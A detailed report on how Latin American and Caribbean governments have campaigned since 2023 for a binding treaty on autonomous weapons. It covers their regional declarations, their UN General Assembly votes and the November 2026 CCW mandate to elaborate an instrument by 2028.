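# Latin American and Caribbean states and the campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

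## What autonomous weapons are and where states negotiate about them

Since 2023 nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human action. The governments want the treaty to ban some of these weapons and set conditions on the others. No such treaty exists yet. In November 2026 states at a conference in Geneva agreed to draft an international instrument over the next two years, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

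### Which weapons are at issue

States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons, but the working definitions are similar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives a detailed one in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure properties like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections. The weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it may not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

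Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines that explode on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A more typical example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun such as the American Phalanx, which warships use to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target, also qualify.

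A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The American MQ-9 Reaper has nobody on board, but a crew on the ground watches its video feed, picks the target and fires. A drone that steers itself, or that locks on to a target a person has already chosen, also falls outside the definition, because autonomy in navigation is separate from autonomy in choosing what to strike.

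Software that only suggests targets also falls outside the definition. The best-known case is Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that the program marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and that Israeli officers then decided whether to attack them. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an officer who approves every suggestion adds little judgment of their own. Still, the ICRC treats such tools as a separate subject, and the definition under discussion in Geneva covers only systems that can engage a target themselves.

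The Geneva talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, defines these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still applies if a person set the target parameters beforehand or if the weapon is used only to destroy objects, despite the word "lethal". The draft allows certain types of systems to be excluded later, so the status of older automatic defences is not quite settled.

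According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far generally aimed these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly kept them away from civilians, and had an operator watching who could intervene. Mines are the main exception. But the ICRC sees militaries investing in swarms, offensive weapons and weapons that can attack a wider range of targets. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in Ukraine.

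### Human control, and why "ban" is shorthand

Most supporters of a treaty base their case on meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand, direct and be able to limit a weapon's use of force. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, broke this standard into components at a regional conference in Costa Rica in 2023. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, she says control depends partly on the operator, who must be able to understand how the system works, partly on the technology, which must be predictable and reliable, and partly on the operation, which needs limits in time and space. A naval gun that fires only at fast objects approaching the ship, and is operated by a trained sailor, meets all of these conditions reasonably well. A munition that searches a city for hours, using a target-recognition model that nobody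 in the chain of command can explain, meets none of them.

States have not agreed on the exact content of the standard or on its name. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, a survey of national positions from the US military academy at West Point, records that the United States and Russia reject the term. The Geneva draft instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that heading it lists measures much like Docherty's: limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes; a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters; and a way to deactivate it in time or have it destroy or disable itself. But the draft provides only that states "should" take these measures, while its prohibitions use the stronger "it is prohibited".

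The prohibitions-and-regulations approach sorts weapons by how far a person can control them and by what they strike. Docherty and the ICRC propose nearly the same two bans. One covers weapons that by their nature escape human control, which the ICRC describes as weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The other covers weapons that target people. All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under conditions. The ICRC would confine them to targets that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a civilian bus carrying soldiers. It would also limit how long, how widely and how often they may strike, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision wherever feasible.

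Most supporters want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and sets conditions on others, so "ban", the usual word in headlines, is shorthand. A navy could keep its missile defences under such a treaty. Some states, including Serbia and Kiribati according to the Lieber Institute, want a total prohibition. Weapons law already combines bans and conditions. A 1996 agreement on landmines set conditions such as fencing and monitoring. Most states then judged those conditions too weak for mines that a person sets off and banned that type in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful.

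The Geneva draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, but it does not ban weapons that target people. Several of its other prohibitions restate existing law, which already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC endorsed a later version as a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions: a ban on weapons that target people, and the limit to targets that are military by nature, which the drafters had removed. The ICRC found it hard to picture realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not risk striking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warned that police forces and armed groups might acquire such weapons.

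### The two forums

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has been in force since 1983 and has 128 parties. The Convention is a framework whose own articles ban no weapon. The rules are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a state joining the Convention must accept at least two, so coverage is uneven. In July 2023, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 parties to the Convention, of which 119 had accepted the protocol on fragments and 97 the one on unexploded munitions.

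The CCW's attraction is its membership, which includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. A protocol that these states accepted would cover the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons. The drawback is that the parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision by objecting. The Convention's text does not mention consensus, but the practice is firm and affects even the choice of single words. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, recounts that in November 2026 some governments would not accept "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate".

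The other forum is the UN General Assembly in New York, where every UN member has a seat and a majority can adopt a decision over objections. Disarmament questions go first to its First Committee, which includes all members. In October 2026, 163 states voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

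Such a vote does not create law or bind the governments that support it, because under the UN Charter the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are recommendations. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions may still provide evidence that a rule of customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as obligatory, exists or is emerging. But the court held that years of Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons had not established such a rule, in part because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolutions on autonomous weapons that the leading military powers oppose would probably face the same difficulty.

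### How a treaty comes about

A new CCW protocol normally passes through four stages.

1. The parties agree on a mandate, the decision that tells the expert group what to produce and by when. Its wording matters a good deal. The mandate of 2023 asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let the group draft for three years without any government conceding that the result would be binding.
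2. The group negotiates. Its chair circulates a text and revises it between sessions. Every paragraph stays provisional, because under the group's working terms nothing has reached consensus until everything has.
3. The parties adopt the finished text as a protocol, again by consensus. Adoption fixes the wording and binds nobody.
4. Each state decides for itself whether to accept the protocol, and notifies the UN Secretary-General if it does. Under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth acceptance. If a war involves a state that has not accepted it, the protocol still governs relations among those that have. It governs their conduct towards the outsider only if the outsider declares that it accepts and applies the same rules.

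A government that dislikes a protocol can decline to join it at the last stage without legal penalty. The consensus rule also lets it stop other governments from writing one.

States could get around the first stage by using Article 8 of the Convention, which allows any party to propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks all parties whether to hold a conference. If a majority agrees, he must convene one and invite every state. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties and has urged governments to use this route if consensus fails. There may be enough support, since Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 70 parties that have declared the expert group's text a good enough basis for negotiations. But those declarations do not commit them to convening a conference over American and Russian objections,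 and many of the same governments said in a joint statement, delivered by Brazil in September 2026, that they were working towards a consensus outcome. It is also unclear how an Article 8 conference would adopt a protocol. The Convention provides only that new protocols are to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", so objectors could still insist on consensus at the end.

States can also negotiate outside the CCW. Willing governments can organise their own talks, as Canada did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and Norway for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, or the General Assembly can vote to convene a conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. Docherty argued in Costa Rica that like-minded states can produce a strong treaty by these routes in 15 months or less. No single state can block the text, but powers that stay away have no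 obligation to follow it, and the treaty needs its own signatures, ratifications and threshold for entry into force.

### The talks before 2023 and the camps today

CCW parties began with informal meetings of experts in 2014 and handed the subject to the expert group in 2017. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty to secure meaningful human control, which Human Rights Watch has recorded as an early step, but the group had no mandate for that. It instead produced eleven non-binding guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. These affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should review new weapons for legality. They contain no prohibition specific to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported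 that by late 2021 most of the parties taking part wanted a new treaty, while a minority held that existing law was enough. The Convention's five-yearly review conference that December ended without a mandate to work towards any form of regulation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022). In 2022, parties that wanted twenty days of talks for the following year got ten, and Stop Killer Robots blamed persistent Russian interventions for a report without substance. That October, 70 states raised the matter at the General Assembly in a joint statement. In November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a 40-page case for negotiating outside the CCW, which Common Dreams (2022) covered.

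The usual figure for support is 130 states. It comes from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, which advocates for the treaty. The published criterion is loose. A state counts if it has expressed "general support" for a legally binding instrument at any time since the monitoring began, even if it has not named a forum, a list of banned weapons or a date. The same team's stricter count, of states ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, stood at 76 in September 2026, and some of those had not explicitly backed a binding treaty. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a third figure, 98, which probably reflects in part which states were present, since not every UN member belongs to the CCW. A large majority is not in doubt, but 130 is best read as an upper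 estimate of the states that would join a treaty soon. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, cites the same monitor's April 2025 tally of 12 states opposed and 54 undecided. In November 2026 the campaign's director still spoke of about a dozen opponents, as quoted in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The United States and Russia lead the opponents, who include Israel.

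## What the region's declarations of 2023 ask for

Latin American and Caribbean governments set out their common position in three texts in 2023. Delegates from across the region adopted the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica in February. The Ibero-American heads of state and government repeated most of it in Santo Domingo in March, and the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration in Port of Spain in September. All three call for a binding treaty, but only the CARICOM declaration specifies which weapons the treaty should ban.

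### The Belén Communiqué

Costa Rica convened the February conference with FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, in La Ribera de Belén, a town near San José. It was the first meeting of a region's governments on the subject, according to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by Docherty and her Human Rights Watch colleague Mary Wareham. Thirteen states from outside the region observed, including the United States and Russia. The Latin American and Caribbean delegates wanted new law. A week earlier than the conference, the United States had proposed a political declaration of non-binding guidelines on military AI, and the Netherlands had published a "call to action" that also created no new law.

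The delegates held that meaningful human control is needed "to prevent further dehumanization of warfare" and to keep individuals accountable and states responsible. The UN Secretary-General reprinted the full English text in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Costa Rica developed both points in its own submission to that report, arguing that handing life-and-death decisions to a weapon reduces people to data points and that unclear responsibility for an unlawful attack makes impunity easier. It therefore wanted every action of such a system to be traceable to a human decision maker.

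The delegates also wanted the new rules to rest on "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", phrases from the Martens Clause, which is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Wareham, 2025) explains that, under the clause, these two standards protect civilians and combatants when no specific law covers a topic. Human Rights Watch believes the clause creates a legal duty to consider ethical concerns. Some lawyers read it more narrowly, as a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty covers an issue. The communiqué does not depend on which reading is right, because the delegates used the clause as a reason to write new rules and did not claim that it already outlaws autonomous weapons.

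The commitments are fairly mild and include no deadline or list of weapons to ban. The delegates "acknowledge the need for further actions" to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and to advance common positions. They also commit to working with international organisations, civil society and academics, and to further discussion of possible recommendations for the CCW "and other multilateral forums".

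Some supporters read more into the communiqué than it contains. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, suggested in *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* that the governments wanted to ban systems that target humans, which the communiqué does not mention. In *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), Amnesty International welcomed a decision to work in forums beyond the CCW, but the delegates kept the CCW on their list and cited the draft protocol that some of them had already tabled in Geneva. Article 36, another British campaign group, stayed closer to the wording in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023). It acknowledged that the communiqué contains no specific roadmap, and valued the document for making it normal to do political work outside the CCW.

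Sources also disagree about how many states adopted the communiqué. Article 36, UNA-UK and The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons* give 33, while Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International wrote "more than 30". A campaigners' statement, Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), says 33 states issued the text but lists only 29 participants, omitting Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Adding those four gives 33, which is every independent state in the region. The UN's copy has no list of signatories, so the most likely explanation is that the conference issued the text in the name of the whole region, including the four states that had sent nobody.

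The discrepancy soon mattered little. Nicaragua joined the Ibero-American communiqué and the other three belong to CARICOM, so by October 2023 all 33 states had backed a binding treaty through at least one collective text.

### The Ibero-American summit and the shorter texts

The Ibero-American summit of 25 March brought together 22 countries, including Spain, Portugal and Andorra. Spain and Portugal belong to NATO, so support for a treaty now extended to two allies of the United States. The summit's communiqué also had more political weight than the Belén communiqué because heads of state and government issued it.

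Most of the leaders' declaration follows the Belén text paragraph by paragraph. The leaders added references to human rights law and to the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate force. They also mentioned the responsibility of non-state armed groups and the rights of victims.

The summit governments, however, dropped the word "urgent". The Spanish original, *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), published by the summit's secretariat, SEGIB, has only "promover la negociación" (to promote negotiation). It also refers to a need for new prohibitions, where Belén had an "urgent need". The UN's English translation of the summit text does have "urgent negotiation", probably because the translator reused the English version of Belén. Two omissions of the same word look deliberate, and they may have been made in order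 to include the European governments, though that is a guess.

Other regional bodies took up the subject in the same year. In a speech that September, Sophie Orr, the ICRC's regional director for the Americas, cited three documents as signs of commitment: a resolution of the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, a communiqué of the Central American Integration System (SICA) and a resolution of the Central American Parliament (PARLACEN) (Orr, 2023, *Regulating autonomous weapons*). The Organization of American States includes the United States, so its resolution is not purely a Latin American and Caribbean position.

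### The CARICOM Declaration

The Caribbean governments went further on 6 September 2023, at the end of a two-day conference in Port of Spain. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes the main clauses. The governments committed to working towards a treaty that would ban "unpredictable or uncontrollable" autonomous weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, as well as those "designed or employed to apply force against persons". The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons, though the quoted clauses do not specify the conditions.

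The word "employed" extends the second ban to a weapon built to destroy vehicles but used against people. Both bans closely match what Orr had asked for in her speech to the conference.

CARICOM was less specific when it presented the Declaration to the First Committee a month later. Jamaica's ambassador spoke for the group's 14 UN members in *First Committee General Debate* (Wallace, 2023). He announced support for a treaty banning unpredictable or uncontrollable systems but did not mention the ban on weapons that target people. The omitted ban was the more contested of the two, but a general speech on disarmament has to be selective, so the omission is weak evidence of a retreat.

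The Declaration also covers subjects absent from Belén. The governments want a treaty to take account of the risk that weapons will be diverted to armed groups and terrorists, and of the challenges to "internal and domestic security, including law enforcement and border security". They call on states to address discrimination based on race, nationality, class, religion, gender, age and other status. According to *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"* (Richards, 2023), an article produced jointly with one of the conference's organisers, the governments also agreed to keep a unified position in all relevant forums and asked donors for money and technical help to take part in the talks.

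### Crime, policing and the Caribbean seat at the table

CARICOM explained the Declaration's emphasis on domestic security in a press release. It argued that international discussion had centred on wars and the laws of war, whereas its members also worried about weapons reaching criminals. Wallace told the First Committee that Caribbean states neither make nor export conventional weapons, yet must divert scarce development funds to deal with illegal guns. In April 2023 the group's leaders had declared a "War on Guns" and complained of illegal exports from the United States, as SKNIS's *Declaration by Heads of Government War on Guns* (2023) records.

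Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, speaking in a personal capacity in Port of Spain, imagined a gang programming a drone with facial recognition to kill a judge, a police officer or a political leader. Power stations and water supplies would also be at risk, he said in the address, which Caribbean Times published in shortened form as *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*. Caribbean borders are mostly open sea, which makes small weapons hard to intercept, and he thought the extra policing and intelligence work would be unaffordable. Costa Rica similarly told the UN in its submission that gangs could use such weapons to protect drug shipments, control territory and attack police.

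None of these statements cites a case in which a Caribbean gang has used an autonomous weapon, so the argument is about prevention. The argument is plausible, but a treaty binds governments and would affect gangs only indirectly, by limiting what manufacturers produce and what states allow them to export. It would do little about a weapon assembled from a commercial drone and freely available software. And if these weapons reached the Caribbean the way illegal guns do, many would come from the United States, which opposes the treaty. The ambassador also wanted Caribbean states themselves to ban imports and set heavy penalties for possession and use.

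The references to policing could concern criminals overwhelming small police forces, which is the danger the ambassador sees, or police and border agencies using autonomous weapons themselves, which Docherty had warned about at Belén. The Declaration's wording covers both, but neither fits easily into a CCW protocol because the Convention applies to armed conflict, not ordinary police operations. This gives Caribbean governments a good reason to prefer a broader forum.

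They also had a more practical reason, as most of them did not belong to the CCW. Michael Jones, the head of CARICOM's security agency, IMPACS, told a workshop in July 2023 that only four Caribbean member states were parties (Jamaica Observer, 2023). The four were Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Jamaica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The Convention has gained only two parties worldwide since then, so at least eight of CARICOM's 14 UN members remain outside it.

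Few of the states that had joined the CCW took part in its meetings either. According to Jones, one Caribbean party and one Caribbean observer had attended the Geneva meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014. "Our voices are not heard," he said. His workshop was meant to encourage more states to join the CCW. Two months later, the Declaration encouraged work in the UN General Assembly, where all 14 states already had a seat and a vote.

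### The part played by campaigners and the Red Cross

Campaign groups were closely involved in both regional conferences. Stop Killer Robots held a global meeting in Costa Rica from 20 to 22 February, just before the Belén conference. Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, addressed the closing session and said "We cannot wait any longer", according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital dehumanization paves way killer robots* (2023). Stop Killer Robots had already predicted in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) that the conference would call for treaty negotiations, so the central demand was probably settled before the delegates arrived.

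Stop Killer Robots co-organised the Port of Spain conference with IMPACS, the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the campaign. Some of the Declaration's vocabulary is recognisably the campaign's. "Digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data that a machine acts on, was the title of the campaign's February meeting. The Declaration's "intersectional approach" to discrimination, meaning attention to how different kinds of disadvantage combine, echoes the session at which Soka Gakkai International's Geneva director spoke, which the organisation describes in *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The ICRC is not a member of the campaign, but its president spoke at Belén and Orr spoke in Port of Spain, and both argued for binding rules.

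Several of the region's governments had supported a treaty in Geneva for years, and Jones was already warning about gangs at the July workshop, so it would be wrong to conclude that outsiders wrote the region's policy. But small foreign ministries with few disarmament specialists rely on organisations that have them. It is hard to tell from the declarations alone how many of these governments would keep pressing for a treaty without that help.

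### How far the three texts commit their governments

| | Belén Communiqué | Ibero-American communiqué | CARICOM Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Called for, but no weapons specified | Called for, but no weapons specified | Unpredictable or uncontrollable systems; systems designed or employed against people |
| Regulations | Called for, to guarantee meaningful human control | As in Belén, with more emphasis on human rights law | For all other autonomous weapons |
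| Forum | CCW and other multilateral forums | CCW and other multilateral forums | UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums |
| Commitment | To promote "urgent negotiation" and common positions | To promote negotiation and common positions | To work towards a treaty and keep a unified position |

All three declarations are political statements. No parliament had to ratify them, and a government could change its mind without breaking any law. The CARICOM text contains the firmest promise, since other members can hold a government to a unified position.

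The governments do not say in any of the three declarations that a treaty should go ahead without the United States, Russia or other major military powers. They leave the possibility open mainly by not making consensus a condition or requiring any particular state to take part. "Other multilateral forums" is broad enough to include the General Assembly, and perhaps talks among willing states alone. At Belén, according to Just Security, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago both welcomed the possibility of action outside the CCW.

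But "inclusive" in the Caribbean text points mostly towards bringing in small states that the CCW leaves out, rather than proceeding without large ones. Wallace's speech to the First Committee gives the clearest hint of whether CARICOM might proceed without them. He praised the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, as a necessary response to paralysis in the older nuclear talks. He did not extend that argument to autonomous weapons, and elsewhere in the speech he said that non-binding agreements had been of "tremendous assistance" against the illegal arms trade.

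## How the region's governments have pursued a treaty in Geneva and New York

The governments behind the 2023 declarations still disagree mainly about where to negotiate a treaty. Brazil has worked hardest inside the CCW in Geneva, where the United States and Russia take part but can block any decision. Caribbean governments lean towards the General Assembly in New York, because most have no vote in Geneva. Mexico and Costa Rica have kept both routes open. Until November 2026 no government had to choose, since they could all use their votes in New York to press for negotiations in Geneva.

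### A draft protocol for Geneva

Several Latin American governments had a treaty text ready before the Belén conference. In 2022 a group that included Argentina and Costa Rica proposed a draft sixth protocol to the CCW, known as Protocol VI. It would ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and regulate the rest. The revised version of May 2023 had fourteen sponsors, nine of them Latin American: Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Uruguay.

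Most of the sponsors already spoke in Geneva as a bloc, the G13. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, Guatemala delivered the bloc's statement at the December 2021 review conference, and Venezuela spoke for the much larger Non-Aligned Movement.

The sponsors drafted a protocol, accepting that their text would need consensus. Costa Rica therefore had a proposal before the CCW while hosting a conference that looked to "other multilateral forums". These efforts were compatible because a government can try Geneva first and take the same text elsewhere if others block it. Mexico had welcomed that possibility at Belén. But the expert group had no mandate to negotiate the draft and never did.

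Brazil was not a sponsor, probably because its ambassador Flávio Damico chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023. A chair who needs every delegation's agreement cannot easily promote one side's text. The results were modest. In May 2023 the group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which existing law already prohibited. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands then became chair, under the group's first three-year mandate. The parties wanted the work finished by the end of 2025 if possible, he told diplomats in a briefing (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), but it took until September 2026.

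### The votes in New York

Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly every year since 2023. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) report the First Committee's votes, and Løvold reports those for 2026.

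| Year | Yes–no–abstain | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | That the CCW complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The full Assembly confirmed the first three as resolutions 78/241 (152–4–11), 79/62 (166–3–15) and 80/57 (164–6–7). Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, points to the rise from 152 to 166 votes in favour. Votes in favour in the committee fell from 164 to 161 over the same period, so the increase probably has more to do with attendance than persuasion.

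The 2024 resolution helped the Caribbean most, because it gave states outside the CCW their first formal talks on the subject. But in 2025 and 2026 a majority of the Assembly returned the issue to the Geneva talks, and the Assembly has not yet voted to open its own treaty negotiations.

No Latin American or Caribbean state opposed the resolution or abstained in 2023. Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three no votes in 2024. Israel and the United States, which had voted yes in 2023 and 2024, joined them in 2026. Within the region, Grenada voted yes in the 2024 plenary but did not vote in the committee, most likely because its small mission had no delegate present. Venezuela had lost its vote in these years over unpaid UN dues.

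Some of the region's states may have abstained. Løvold names the five states that voted against the resolution in 2026 but not the nine that abstained. Argentina and Nicaragua are the most likely in the region to have done so, since both abstained in 2025 on a separate resolution about military AI.

### Argentina's change of direction

Argentina co-sponsored draft Protocol VI and joined the region's communiqués under President Alberto Fernández. Javier Milei succeeded him in December 2023 and moved the country's foreign policy close to that of the United States. Two years later Argentina voted against a resolution on a closely related issue, the risks of using AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. France, Israel and Russia were among the eight other states that opposed it, while 118 voted in favour. Argentina and Mexico had called for the same autonomous weapons treaty in 2023, but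 Mexico helped to propose this resolution, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025).

That vote concerned nuclear command, a separate subject, so it does not prove that Argentina has given up on a treaty. Argentina's activity in Geneva does suggest at least a loss of interest. Automated Decision Research counted interventions at the expert group's session of March 2026. Brazil made ten or more, and Cuba, Mexico, Colombia and Panama made at least five each. The count does not name Argentina among the frequent speakers, but it does not name Costa Rica either, and a small delegation may let a group speak for it.

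The Dominican Republic is more mildly ambivalent. It hosted the Ibero-American summit that called for a binding treaty, and it has also endorsed the non-binding, US-led political declaration on military AI. A government can consistently do both. Austria has also endorsed the declaration, and no government has done more for the treaty at the General Assembly. Endorsement becomes a problem for the campaign only if a government starts to treat the declaration's guidelines as a substitute for a treaty.

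### Brazil's coalition and the September text

After its time as chair ended, Brazil began to gather states willing to negotiate on the expert group's draft. In September 2025 it spoke for 42 countries, which declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". By November there were 44, and they submitted their statement as a working paper to the CCW's annual meeting. The meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

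Brazil returned in September 2026 with 47 countries in support of the text. The African Group had also backed it, which brought the campaign's stricter count to 76 states. The 70 CCW parties among them were a majority of the convention's 128, but the CCW decides by consensus, so they could only try to persuade the other 58.

The expert group adopted its report on 5 September. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News. A United Nations transcript shows that the presiding diplomat congratulated the group on reaching consensus at a preparatory meeting later that month. The text did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

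Reaching agreement also meant weakening the text. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian representatives deleted or weakened provisions that had wide support. One person familiar with the talks described it to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The 76 states had supported versions under discussion between May 2025 and the first day of the final session. Those versions were stronger than the text the group adopted, so the figure does not show approval of the September report.

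### One year or two

The expert group's mandate was expiring, so the CCW's review conference in November had to decide what came next. In late September, ministers and UN officials met in New York at a forum whose sponsors included six governments and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. According to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), they called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin at the CCW conference, even though they were meeting at the seat of the General Assembly.

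In October, Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in formally proposing to negotiate a protocol within a year. The expert group would meet for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft to that year's annual meeting. The seven states proposed to build on the elements agreed in September and did not list any weapons to ban. This approach left the hardest questions for the negotiations but gave opponents fewer provisions to attack in advance.

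Mexico had been open to leaving the CCW in 2023, but by signing the proposal it asked the CCW for one more attempt, with a short deadline. The deadline may have been the condition for staying, since supporters would know by the end of 2027 if the powers had stalled and could then turn to another forum. This is an inference from the proposal's design, as the seven did not announce such a plan.

On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer released a different draft mandate. He was due to chair the review conference committee that would handle the question, so he wrote the text to find agreement among all the parties, not to state Peru's own position. Schialer also wanted a draft protocol, but by 2028, with 15 days of negotiation in each of two years. This allowed five more days than the seven had asked for but delayed the result by a year.

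For supporters of a treaty, the choice between the two timelines was mainly about risk. More time might bring in hesitant governments, but it would also give opponents more sessions to weaken the text and armed forces another year to deploy the weapons before any rules existed. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year limit. It urged governments to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, calling such a process "a meaningless waste of resources".

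### The November conference

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Once discussion began, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Brazil's delegate said on the Wednesday that these weapons were already in use and that "we are late in developing these norms and rules." The quotation comes from a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

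The most detailed account of how the mandate then shrank is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but the news agencies describe the same outcome. The wording changed in roughly this order:

1. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, the sign of disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
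2. On Friday afternoon delegates were looking at a "framework protocol" that would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
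5. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Under the mandate that the conference adopted on 21 November, states have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument might become a binding protocol, but only if the parties also agree to that by consensus.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to "further consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, as reprinted by the United Nations (2025). They have now asked for the instrument itself. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president, Julien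 Thöni, said that the next stage should work out which weapons the laws of war allow states to forbid and which they can regulate, The New Indian Express reported. Supporters want this approach, but delegates had removed the matching words from the text, so it rests on the president's description.

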